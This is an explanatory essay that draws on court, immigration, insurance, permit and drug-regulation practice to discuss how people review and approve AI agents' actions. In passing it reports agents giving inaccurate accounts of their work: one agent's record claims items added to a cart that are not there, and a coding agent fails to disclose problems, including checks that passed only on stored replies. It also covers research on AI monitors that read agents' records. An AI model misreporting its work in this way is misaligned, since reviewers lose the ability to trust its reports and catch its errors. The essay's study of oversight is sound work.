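The court modified 21% of applications in 2024 and 32% in 2025. (One application from 2024 was still pending at the end of that year.) These percentages aren't comparable with Walton's 24.4%, because they count only changes to the orders that the government asked the court to sign. If the court's questions only led the government to add evidence, the application counts as granted without change.

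The Justice Department also counts only final applications, and it reports that the court modified just 8 in 2025. The court therefore seems to have intervened quite a lot that year if the count starts with drafts, but hardly at all if it starts with final versions. Records of agents' actions could mislead people in the same way. If a user sends a deletion back twice and then approves it, a log that keeps only the last call shows one proposal and one approval. To know whether its reviewers are having any effect, a company needs to keep the first version too.

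The number of applications the court changed doesn't prove that it reviewed them well. A modification can be as small as a new duty to report back, and outsiders can't see whether the changes protected anybody. The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO, a technology magazine, that the 24.4% figure was practically useless without knowing what kind of push-back it represented, and he doubted that the push-back was very forceful.

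### When the reviewer becomes a co-author

Walton also wrote that the court's lawyers may meet the government's two or three times a week. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that this could make the court look "hand in glove" with the people it is supposed to check. The same worry applies to anyone who edits what they review. A reviewer who has helped write a proposal may want it to succeed, and is poorly placed to notice their own mistakes. McAfee made the same complaint about journal referees.

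Some of the evidence from agents is similar. Twelve of Pista's 16 users felt more ownership of the finished spreadsheet than with the plain version. One trusted it enough to feel less need to check thoroughly, and saw this as an advantage. Dietvorst and colleagues found in a third study that people who could modify the model's forecasts were more likely to believe the model was better than they were.

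But Sabouri and colleagues also found that Pista's users could explain what the agent had done in more detail, which ought to help them spot errors. And in the study by He and colleagues, people who took part in the planning became less confident in the plan, and their overall trust in the agent didn't change significantly. None of these studies tested whether people who had edited an action were worse at catching a remaining fault in it than people who hadn't. Researchers could easily test this by planting two errors in a proposal, one obvious and one subtle, and comparing how often people find the subtle one after fixing the obvious one themselves and after someone else did.

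The objection also depends on the reviewer being independent before making the edit. An agent's user often isn't, and so has little independence to lose by editing. The objection matters more in a company where one employee runs the agent and another approves its actions, because if the second employee edits an action, nobody is left to check the result.

Rewriting an action is the form of amendment most likely to let an error through unchecked, because only the reviewer who made the edit has seen it. A reviewer who approves part of a list adds nothing new to it. When the reviewer returns the list for correction, the agent writes the new version and the reviewer checks it, though the reviewer may check less strictly if it follows their own instructions.

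The surveillance court keeps the roles partly separate, because a staff lawyer handles most of the back-and-forth and the judge decides. A company could likewise require a second person to approve any rewritten call above a certain size. If the reviewer works alone, a program like Anthropic's classifier could check the rewritten command as it would an agent's. The software could also count the affected records before it runs the edited command. A reviewer who had got the invoice condition backwards would then see 600 records instead of the expected 3,400.

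## Asking for more information before deciding

A reviewer can take 600 customers off a deletion list only after finding out that they don't belong on it. If the approval prompt shows only a database command, the reviewer may need to hold the decision and ask. The concept of value of information implies that asking is worthwhile only if the reply could change the decision. Whether it could depends on what the reviewer asks and where the reply comes from.

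### The parts of a request for information

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides applications for work visas and permanent residence, has unusually detailed rules for requesting more information through a "request for evidence" (RFE). Under USCIS's *Issuance of Certain RFEs and NOIDs* (2018), officers should use an RFE to name the requirement the applicant hasn't proved and explain why the evidence so far falls short. They should also request any required document that is missing and give examples of other evidence that would do. Officers should put all their questions in one RFE where possible, and applicants must send everything back together. If only part of it arrives, the officer decides using the evidence available.

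Officers can answer some questions without asking the applicant. For example, they can look up a company's structure on a state's business website. Someone reviewing an agent's action often has a similar choice, because the approval software could query the customer database without involving the agent.

| Part of the request | Immigration application | Deletion of 4,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
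| Question | Which requirement is unproven, and why | Which of these customers have open invoices? |
| Who answers | The applicant, unless the officer can find the fact in official or public records | The approval software, by querying the database |
| What counts as evidence | Required documents or suitable alternatives | The query and its full result, rather than a summary |
| Deadline | At most 12 weeks, with no extension | One hour |
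| If no answer comes | The officer can deny the application | The software blocks the deletion |

Without a rule for unanswered questions, the deletion stays pending until someone else finds it, and that person may approve it without knowing that a question is still open.

USCIS also uses a notice of intent to deny (NOID), in which the officer explains a planned denial and gives the applicant up to 30 days to respond. Officers generally have to do this before relying on damaging information the applicant doesn't know about. A reviewer could likewise tell an agent, "I plan to block this because 600 of these customers have open invoices." Unlike "Are you sure?", this gives the agent a specific claim to check.

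### When a denial does the work of a question

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. According to KFF, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the denials that were appealed.

KFF gives two possible explanations. The insurers may have denied requests that they should have approved, or the original requests may have lacked documents that the doctors then sent with the appeal. If documents were missing, it would have been better to ask for them than to deny the request, because most people never appeal a denial.

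The 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, so it isn't the share of all denials that were mistakes. About 380,000 denials were reversed, or 9% of the 4.1 million, and nobody reconsidered the 88.5% that went unappealed. The share of all denials that would have been reversed on appeal could be anywhere from 9%, if every unappealed denial would have been upheld, to 98%, if every one would have been overturned. Doctors presumably appeal more readily when they have a strong case, so the true share is probably well below 80.7%, but we can't tell from these figures how far below.

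In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, refusing a prior authorization request is much like returning it for correction, because the provider can correct the request and resubmit it as often as necessary. The program requires prior authorization for only a few services, many of which it chose because of unnecessary use, and it refused 22.9% of about 628,000 requests in 2024.

In 2022, the last year with comparable figures, only 6.4% of traditional Medicare's refusals went to appeal, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. We would expect this if providers supply missing documents by resubmitting and save appeals for real disagreements, so it gives some support to the idea that missing documents explain many of the reversals in Medicare Advantage. The support is weak because the two programmes review different services and results vary widely even within traditional Medicare,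 where 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment succeeded, compared with 26.3% for ambulance transport.

In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US health department examined the files for a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. In some cases the insurer had said that documents were missing when the records it already held were sufficient. Asking the doctor for more information wouldn't have fixed those cases, because the insurer's reviewer hadn't properly used the evidence already available.

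KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports a 12% denial rate in Medicare Advantage for 2025, with 67% of appeals succeeding. These figures cover only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by each insurer's membership instead of counting every request equally, so they don't show that denials rose by half in a year.

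The weighting alone can make a large difference. In 2024 UnitedHealth received 1.0 requests per member and denied 12.8% of them, while Elevance received 3.0 and denied 4.2%. If the two had the same number of members, their combined denial rate would be 6.4% when weighted by requests and 8.5% when weighted by members.

How often appeals succeed also depends on who reviews the case next. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care (private plans in the public programme for people on low incomes) and the plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic medical review. Appeals succeeded 47% of the time in Medicaid managed care and 43% of the time in marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers re-examine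 their denials more carefully.

Insurers also had to publish how many requests they approved after taking extra time. That figure might have shown how often waiting changes a decision, but insurers reported it so inconsistently that KFF left it out.

### US immigration officers lose and regain the power to refuse without asking

USCIS's *Requests for Evidence and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2013) required officers to ask for more evidence unless there was "no possibility" that it could lead to approval. In practice, they could refuse without asking only when the law gave no basis for approval, such as an application for a family visa for a cousin.

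USCIS changed this for applications received after 11 September 2018. Officers could now deny an application without first asking for more information if it lacked required evidence or didn't establish that the applicant qualified. The agency wanted to discourage "placeholder" applications, which people filed with little evidence to get side benefits, such as a work permit, while the case was pending. USCIS (2018) also said it didn't want to punish innocent mistakes, and promised checklists of the evidence required for each form.

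In June 2021 USCIS returned to its 2013 approach, under which officers request more evidence if it could show that the applicant qualifies (LexisNexis, 2021). It reversed course again on 5 August 2026 with *Evidence, Requests for Evidence, and Notices of Intent to Deny* (2026), which restored officers' full discretion. The change applied immediately, even to pending applications, so someone who had sent an incomplete application under the old policy, expecting to be asked for more, could be refused instead. Officers also no longer have to give applicants the full 12 weeks to reply.

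These reversals look like a natural experiment in removing the duty to ask. The best figures are for H-1B petitions, which employers file to hire skilled foreign workers. The first two columns of percentages below come from *USCIS releases annual stats for FY2019* (2019), a summary of official data by the immigration law firm BAL. The last two are calculated from those figures and BAL's overall approval rates. All percentages are shares of completed petitions, except "approved after a request", which is a share of the petitions on which officers asked for evidence.

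| Year to September | Asked for evidence | Approved after a request | Denied after a request | Denied without a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 22.3% | 83.2% | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| 2016 | 20.8% | 78.9% | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| 2017 | 21.4% | 73.6% | 5.6% | 1.8% |
| 2018 | 38.0% | 62.4% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| 2019 | 40.2% | 65.4% | 13.9% | 1.3% |

Denials doubled between 2017 and 2018, but the new policy covered less than three weeks of the 2018 figures. In 2019, when officers could deny petitions without asking for more information, they did so for only 1.3% of petitions, a smaller share than in 2017. The rate of requests for information also rose, according to National Law Review, from 45.6% in October to December 2017 to 60% in the same months of 2018, the first full quarter after the change.

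Letting officers refuse without first asking for more information therefore made little visible difference to H-1B petitions. Lawyers usually prepare these petitions for employers, so few may have been incomplete enough to refuse at once. The effect could have been larger for family applications that people filled in themselves, which these figures don't cover.

Most of the rise in denials must have had another cause, and a fall in the approval rate after a request suggests that officers were also applying a stricter standard. If they had only begun to ask about more borderline petitions, that rate should have risen, because the extra petitions would have been stronger. In October 2017, USCIS had told officers to stop deferring to its own earlier approvals when an employer wanted to extend a worker's stay.

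The fall in denials has competing explanations too. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Data from USCIS shows declining approvals* gives denial rates for petitions for new H-1B employment of 21% in 2019, 13% in 2020 and 4% in 2021. Much of that fall came before June 2021, when USCIS again required officers to ask for more information. NFAP (2026), a report by a US policy research group, points to a 2020 legal settlement that limited the agency's ability to deny H-1B petitions. USCIS also changed its rules on urgent cases and extended some work permits on the same day it restored the requirement to ask, according to its *Updated Guidance on Expedite Criteria, RFEs and NOIDs, and EAD Validity Periods* (2021).

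Requests for evidence became rarer after immigration officers were again required to make them. Envoy Global's *H-1B Requests for Evidence, Explained* reports that officers requested evidence for 16.2% of H-1B petitions in 2021 and 9.6% in 2022. They approved 85.5% of the petitions for which they requested evidence in 2022.

That approval rate doesn't show whether the questions were useful. The extra evidence may have led officers to approve good petitions they would otherwise have refused, or most of the petitions may have been strong enough already and the requests only delayed them. A log of reviewers' questions to an agent would have the same problem. To find out whether the questions help, a company could have its reviewers record what they would have decided before they see the reply, and count how often the reply changes their minds.

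### Questions that stop the clock

Asking can also be a way to avoid deciding. Suppose a building authority has 60 days to decide an application, and the count pauses while it waits for the builder to answer a question. If it asks three questions one after another and the builder takes 30 days to answer each, the builder can wait 150 days for a decision even though the authority meets its deadline. Asking all three at once would cut the wait to 90 days.

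California's Permit Streamlining Act limits this tactic by separating the check for missing documents from the decision. A public agency has 30 days after it receives an application for a development project to state in writing whether the application is complete. If the agency misses that deadline, the application counts as complete. The agency must list anything missing. After the agency accepts the application as complete, it may ask the applicant to clarify or correct the required information, but it can't add new requirements.

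The USCIS and California rules both put the burden on whoever is causing the delay. An immigration application can fail if the applicant doesn't answer, whereas a California application moves forward if the agency doesn't. Under California's rule, though, an agency that overlooks a missing study in the first 30 days may have to decide without it.

A question can waste time if the answer is already in the file. In the 2018 questions and answers, applicants complained to USCIS that officers sometimes requested documents the applicants had already submitted. Someone reviewing an agent's actions might do the same if the log is long and asking is easier than reading it.

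Employees who review other people's agents might have a reason to stall by asking one question at a time, particularly if the company measures how quickly each request leaves their queue. Measuring the total time from proposal to decision would remove the advantage of doing so. Ordinary users have little reason to stall an agent that is doing their own work.

A completeness check is also easier to automate for agents than for buildings. Software could hold back any deletion request that lacks a reason, a count of the affected records or a sample of them. The reviewer would then have fewer questions, and the agent could usually supply what was missing in seconds. However, the check only ensures that the information is present, and the agent may have got it wrong.

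### Where the answer comes from

When asked for more information, an immigration applicant often provides a document that someone else issued. If an agent replies "None of these customers has an open invoice", the reviewer has only the agent's own claim, and the model that wrote it may be the same one that misjudged the records.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's record listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

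So a log is better evidence than the agent's own account only if it records what the software did. For the customer deletion, the software could record the exact query the agent ran on the invoices and the result. The reviewer might then notice that the agent had searched only for invoices more than 90 days overdue. But the reviewer has to find that query among everything else in the log and know enough to see what is wrong with it.

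A preview shows what the pending action would do. The approval software can turn the deletion command into a search and report that it matches 4,000 records, 600 of them with open invoices. If the agent has no part in running the search, the reviewer doesn't have to rely on its honesty. But somebody has to think of including invoices, because the total alone would have raised no concern. The preview can also go out of date if a customer places an order before the reviewer approves the deletion.

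In a test run, the agent carries out the action on a copy of the data. This can reveal effects that a count of records would miss, such as the removal of 600 current customers from the mailing list in the agent's next step. A test run takes more work to set up, and its accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the real system. If the copy has no link to the mailing list, for example, the test will not show the removals. A payment to a supplier is harder to test because the outcome depends partly on the supplier's systems.

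A reviewer who wants one number can usually get it from a preview. A test run is better for a change with many later steps. The agent's explanation is still useful for learning what it was trying to do, which the reviewer can't find in the database.

### Whether more evidence helps people find errors

The first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues shows how easily people miss an agent's assumptions. Participants asked an agent whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. Four of the twelve participants also said that when the agent stopped for approval, they wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting its suggestion. This is direct evidence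 that some people want more ways to respond, but not that having them would improve decisions.

In a second study, 12 people judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary that linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

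The researchers then built a fuller version of the checklist, with links to the underlying evidence, and compared it with Magentic-UI's ordinary display. Another 12 people each judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

| | Ordinary display | Checklist with linked evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

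The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, and the time saving is also uncertain with so few people. The rise in misplaced confidence is more worrying, although its size is uncertain too.

The checklist's green ticks may have contributed. The researchers marked requirements according to the agent's own record, so a step that the agent wrongly recorded as done still got a tick. The tick looked like an independent check but only repeated the agent's claim. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Few people would do this in everyday use.

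In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check a coding agent's work. They had 36 people write short Python programs with an agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants knew that code could pass those tests and still be wrong, and they could inspect it, run their own examples or question the agent.

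Participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases. Their confidence was little guide to success, since they rated it at least 4 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Time was a better guide, as they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Most reviewers who missed a fault had done some checking. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Asking the agent to check its code or rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, and even a sensible test of cancelled charges would pass. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should be zero.

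Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 cases. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 they produced evidence that could reveal the fault. They recognized what that evidence meant in 30 cases and fixed the fault in 26 of them. They fixed two more faults by other means. The most common failure, in 23 cases, was making only general checks, which left participants without useful evidence. In five cases, they had this evidence but misread it.

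If people questioned an agent at an approval gate in the same way, many would ask questions like "Is this correct?" and learn little from the reply. Software could help by suggesting questions whose answers help tell a good action from a bad one, such as "Which of these customers have open invoices?" before a deletion. Practice may also help. After participants saw how their first three programs had performed, they fixed 51% of hidden faults, up from 28%. They were no more likely to check beyond the required tests, but the checks they made were better targeted.

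The results may not fully apply to approval prompts. Participants were responsible for finishing a program, so they had minutes to investigate. Skill also mattered, as beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%. A user who can't read code might struggle to ask a useful question about it.

Another AI model could look for the evidence instead. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models as monitors, which read an agent's record and point out decisions that the user should check. Part of the test used 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent did. The monitors saw only what came before the objection.

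Each monitor received either the raw record or a version that ordinary software had organized by task, with every item linked to its source. With the raw record, the monitors cited at least one of the right pieces of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. The organized version raised this rate for all eight models, by about six percentage points on average. Longer records were harder. Three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the raw records and 42% on the longest third, where organizing the record added 11 points.

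Finding the evidence didn't guarantee that a monitor understood it. One model cited the right evidence more often with the organized record but was slightly worse at identifying the decision that needed checking. Sun and colleagues measured what models found, so their results don't show that people given the same material would make better choices.

The coding agent Codex had failed to disclose an important problem in each of five research tasks. When tested with the method, which gave it organized evidence and instructions on when to review it, Codex disclosed all five problems. In one task, the agent's checks of its connection to an outside service had passed only because the software reused stored replies. A reviewer who asked whether the checks had passed would have received a truthful yes, but asking when the service had last replied to a live request would have exposed the problem.

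## Approval with conditions in permits and drug regulation

A reviewer sometimes has to decide before every question can be answered. A drug company can show fairly quickly that a cancer drug shrinks tumours, but it may need years to show that patients live longer. If the regulator waits for the survival results, some patients will die before they can try the drug. The regulator can instead approve the drug on condition that the company finishes the research.

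An applicant must meet some conditions before acting, such as "back up the customer database, then delete the 4,000 records", and others afterwards, such as "for the next 30 days, restore any record that turns out to be in use". The applicant has a reason to make the backup because the deletion can't go ahead without it. Once the records are gone, the applicant gains nothing from looking for mistakes, so someone else has to check that the later duty is carried out.

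| Release | What can go ahead | What is owed | Who checks | On a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation permit | Work on the foundations | Full plans that meet the building code | Building official, before the rest goes up | The official withholds the permit for the rest |
| Temporary certificate of occupancy | People move into the finished part | The remaining work, by a set date | Building official, at renewal | The official can refuse renewal or order people out |
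| US wetland permit | Filling the wetland | Restored or new wetland, often elsewhere | Army Corps of Engineers | The Corps can seek penalties or suspend the permit |
| Accelerated drug approval | Sales of the drug | A trial that confirms the benefit | Food and Drug Administration | The agency can withdraw the approval |
| Antibiotic with later review | The first days of treatment | A review after two or three days | Pharmacist or infection specialist | The reviewer advises a change, which the doctor may decline |

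### Building before the plans are finished

The International Building Code, a model code widely used in the United States, lets an official issue a permit for a building's foundations before the architect has submitted plans for the rest. The builder must file enough information to show that the foundations comply, and proceeds at its own risk, with no assurance of a permit for the whole building. If the final plans need deeper foundations, the builder must redo the work at its own expense.

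The official gives up little control, because the rest of the building still needs a permit and a builder can't put up ten storeys unnoticed. But the arrangement relies on the builder having money to lose, which an agent doesn't have. If a reviewer lets an agent start moving a database before the agent has worked out the later steps, and the next step turns out to be unacceptable, the user is left with a database split between two places. A bad fallback like this makes the reviewer more willing to accept whatever the agent proposes next, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets.

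Near the end of a project, the same code allows a temporary certificate of occupancy, which lets people use part of a building before the work is complete if they can do so safely. Officials check safety before issuing the certificate, and the owner must finish the remaining work by a deadline. In New York City these certificates usually last 90 days and owners can renew them, so a building can be occupied under temporary certificates for years.

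Officials renew partly because enforcing the deadline may mean ordering out residents who have done nothing wrong. The owner, meanwhile, has less reason to hurry once the flats are occupied. New York has since added an interim certificate for finished parts of a building, which has no expiry date. This spares owners the renewals, but officials also lose the chance to ask about the unfinished work at each one.

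### Promises to repair environmental damage

Under the US National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of projects they fund or permit. If the effects would be significant, the agency has to write a full impact statement, which can take years. If not, it can write a shorter assessment that ends in a "finding of no significant impact". An agency can also reach this finding for a project that would otherwise cause significant damage if the developer promises measures that would reduce the damage below that level.

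The promise then both limits the damage and exempts the project from the full study. If the developer breaks the promise, the project may do the kind of harm that calls for a full study without having had one.

Federal rules on these promises have become looser. In 2024 the White House's Council on Environmental Quality required agencies that relied on such measures to make them enforceable and publish a monitoring plan. The Council withdrew all its regulations under the act in 2025 and made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies can still base a finding on promised measures, but whether anyone must check that they are carried out now depends mostly on each agency's procedures and the terms of the permit. Courts have also become less likely to intervene, since the Supreme Court told judges in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) to defer substantially to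 agencies about how much environmental study is enough.

Regulators who rarely refuse permits and rely on conditions instead may not check that those conditions are met. The Army Corps of Engineers, for example, refuses well under 1% of applications to fill wetlands, and commonly requires the developer to restore or create wetland in exchange. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 152 permit files in which the developer was responsible for this work. Of the 89 files that required monitoring reports, only 21 contained evidence that the Corps had received them. Only 15% of the 152 files contained evidence of an inspection.

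Those figures describe paperwork. A developer may have built a good wetland without reporting on it, but in most cases the Corps had no way of knowing.

A badly written condition can fail before anyone checks compliance. The Australian National Audit Office examined federal environmental approvals in 2020 and found that 79% had conditions that departed from the department's own guidance or contained clerical or administrative errors. These faults made the conditions harder to monitor or less likely to protect the environment. A reviewer who tells an agent to "be careful with recent customers" makes the same mistake, because nobody could later establish whether the agent complied.

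*Lost Nature*, a 2024 survey by researchers at the University of Sheffield, checked 42 new housing developments in five English planning areas, with nearly 6,000 homes in total, for the wildlife features that developers had promised in order to get planning permission. The researchers found 53% of the features, or 34% excluding newly planted trees. Three-quarters of the bird and bat boxes were missing, and so were all the insect boxes.

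A rate of 53% would fall short of the roughly 61% needed for a condition to be better than blocking in the earlier example, where the chance of harm was 20%. The comparison is loose, because a missing bat box matters less than a destroyed pond and an installed box may stay empty. But insect boxes are cheap and easy to check, so developers who skip them are unlikely to be more careful about duties that are expensive and hard to inspect.

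### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early signs that it works, such as how often tumours shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

In June 2020, the FDA approved the lung cancer drug Zepzelca for patients whose cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The confirmatory trial randomly assigned 724 such patients to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, or a standard chemotherapy that their doctor chose. Median survival was 8.7 months with Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months with standard chemotherapy. The company said it would ask the FDA to remove this use from the label, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September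 2026 (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*).

The condition worked, in that the company ran the trial and the FDA acted on the result. But for six years doctors could prescribe a drug that turned out not to extend life compared with older drugs. Those patients may still have benefited from fewer side effects, because serious treatment-related ones affected 35% of people on Zepzelca alone, compared with 64.4% of those on standard chemotherapy.

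Many confirmatory trials run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. As of May 2022, 104 still had unfinished trials. Of those, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, including four with trials between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, public insurance spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs involved.

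The 35 late cases are 34% of the approvals with unfinished trials but 13% of all 278 approvals. Both percentages leave out trials that finished after their due date. RAPS, a professional society for drug and device regulation, reports on a study that counted lateness differently and found that 54% of 177 confirmatory trials had missed their due date.

Researchers have also tracked what happened to the approvals. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) summarizes a study by Ian Liu and colleagues of 46 approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) follows 166 approvals up to August 2024. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers only approvals based on trials without a comparison group, as of August 2025, and includes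 China's similar scheme.

| Cancer drug approvals | Number | Became regular approvals | Still waiting | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2013–2017 (AACR) | 46 | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| US, 1992–2022 (Tibau and colleagues) | 166 | 61% | 20% | 18% |
| US, no comparison group (Du and colleagues) | 161 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| China, no comparison group (Du and colleagues) | 105 | 24% | 74% | 2% |

The three US samples overlap, so their findings aren't independent. China's withdrawal rate is low partly because its scheme is newer and results for most of its drugs are still pending.

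Regular approval often isn't proof that a drug helps patients. Of the 46 approvals in Liu's study, 63% became regular but only 43% showed a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to AACR, so at least nine became regular without showing one. Tibau and colleagues found a significant gain in survival for 34 of the 102 approvals that became regular. Survival is a strict test, because a drug can also improve quality of life. On a broader scale of benefit, the researchers rated 46 of the 98 trials they could score as high and 23 as low.

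The condition on a cancer drug's approval is therefore weaker than it appears. The FDA can accept a trial result showing that the drug delays the cancer's growth, even if it doesn't show that patients live longer. Similarly, a reviewer who releases an agent's deletion on condition that "the agent checks for errors" sets a weak condition if any check would satisfy it.

Failed drugs leave the market sooner than they used to. In Liu's study, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 over the study period. The inspector general found that 13% of all accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal, and that half of those withdrawals had happened since January 2021. A regulator can leave a condition unenforced for decades and then start enforcing it, even though the companies' obligations haven't changed.

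Tibau and colleagues advise patients and doctors to treat a late trial as a warning sign, because drugs that improved survival moved to regular approval after a median of 2.15 years, compared with 3.70 years for the others. Someone waiting for an agent's overdue report on a released action could reasonably treat the delay the same way.

### Requiring the trial to start first

In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before accelerated approval, or within a set time afterwards. Companies must also report progress every six months, according to RAPS. The FDA defined "under way" in a draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). According to Sava's (2025) summary of the guidance, the trial needs a target completion date, demonstrated progress and its first enrolled patients.

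The law requires the company to carry out part of a later duty before it can sell the drug, when it has the most reason to cooperate. Recruiting trial patients is also easier at that stage, because once doctors can prescribe the new drug, patients have less reason to join a trial that might give them the old one.

Data from older approvals suggest that starting the confirmatory trial early helps. In a study by Tibau and colleagues, drugs became regular approvals after a median of 2.78 years if the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.59 years if it wasn't. Part of this gap is expected, because trials that start earlier tend to end earlier. Companies may also start trials sooner for drugs they believe in. The sample stops at the end of 2022, so it doesn't show the law's effect.

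Results under the law are only beginning to appear. Cancer drugs have typically taken about three years to move from accelerated to regular approval, and the first approvals of 2023 have just reached that age. Du and colleagues found that 18 of the 67 US approvals still waiting in August 2025 were overdue, or 27%. That is somewhat lower than the inspector general's 34%, but the two counts cover different drugs, and the newer one includes approvals from both before and after the law.

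### Whether conditions replace refusals

The case for conditions is that they let a careful reviewer approve useful things they would otherwise have to refuse. Earlier research cited by Tibau and colleagues found that accelerated approval brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner than the traditional route, which is a large gain for someone with advanced cancer. The drugs that later proved to extend life are the best argument for the scheme, because a regulator that could only approve or refuse would have kept patients waiting for them.

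The case against conditional approval is that a reviewer who can attach a condition never has to say no. The approval of Tavneos, a drug for a group of rare autoimmune diseases, looks like an example. According to Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, experts inside the FDA argued against approving it, partly because the manufacturer had supplied only limited safety data. In 2021 the FDA approved it anyway and required a safety study of 300 patients.

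By the autumn of 2025 the study had enrolled 21 of them. Meanwhile the FDA had identified dozens of cases in which the drug had possibly or probably caused liver damage, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure. In April 2026 the agency proposed to withdraw the approval. If the agency could only have approved or rejected the drug, it would have had to follow its experts or overrule them outright. The study let it approve the drug and still appear to take their objection seriously.

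Tavneos didn't go through accelerated approval, but the FDA also requires follow-up studies for many ordinary approvals. Hilzenrath found hundreds of required studies behind schedule. RAPS reports that, according to FDA figures for the year to September 2023, 30% of the open requirements were off schedule. But one delayed study with a bad outcome can't show how often regulators attach a condition instead of refusing approval, and reporters naturally pick striking cases.

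Refusal rates are also hard to interpret. The Corps might refuse so few wetland permits because conditions have become an easy way to avoid refusing, or because developers drop or shrink bad projects before the Corps decides, as the US government does with some applications to the surveillance court. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the reviewer would have done if it couldn't attach conditions.

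HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reports concerns about 3 of the 24 drugs examined. If those 24 are typical, most accelerated approvals were defensible when the FDA made them, and the agency probably should have refused a minority. The outcomes are roughly consistent with this. Of the 132 cancer approvals in Tibau's sample that had reached a final outcome, 30 (23%) were withdrawn. Some withdrawals have causes other than a failed trial, and some drugs that stayed on the market do little for patients, so the share of mistaken approvals could be lower or higher.

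Both readings are partly right for the drugs, and approving them with conditions has probably done more good than banning them would have. The wetland and housing audits give less reason for confidence, because the authorities often didn't know whether anyone had complied.

### Antibiotics before and after the first dose

Hospitals provide the closest test of an approval gate against a conditional release. *Feasibility of Core Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions in Community Hospitals* (Anderson, Watson and colleagues, 2019) reports that 30% to 50% of antibiotic use is inappropriate. Overuse encourages resistant bacteria, so some hospitals make doctors get approval before the first dose of certain antibiotics. Others let doctors start treatment, then review it a few days later.

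*The State of Stewardship Research* (Buckel, 2017) summarizes a 2017 trial in which Tamma and colleagues compared the two approaches. For four months, two medical teams needed advance approval from a pharmacist or a doctor training in infectious diseases. For two other teams, a pair of reviewers (such as a specialist pharmacist and a physician) reviewed patients who had been on antibiotics for at least 48 hours and met the team in person every weekday. After a month's break, the teams swapped systems. About 2,700 patients entered hospital under each system, and just over a quarter of them received antibiotics.

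| | Approval before the first dose | Review after 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment broke guidelines on day 1 | 34% | 57% |
| Treatment broke guidelines on day 3 | 41% | 36% |
| Median antibiotic use (days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days) | 8 | 6 |

Prior approval did much better on the first day, but later review did slightly better by the third. Doctors also used fewer antibiotics overall with later review. Deaths, length of stay and infections with *C. difficile*, a gut bacterium that thrives after antibiotics, didn't differ between the two.

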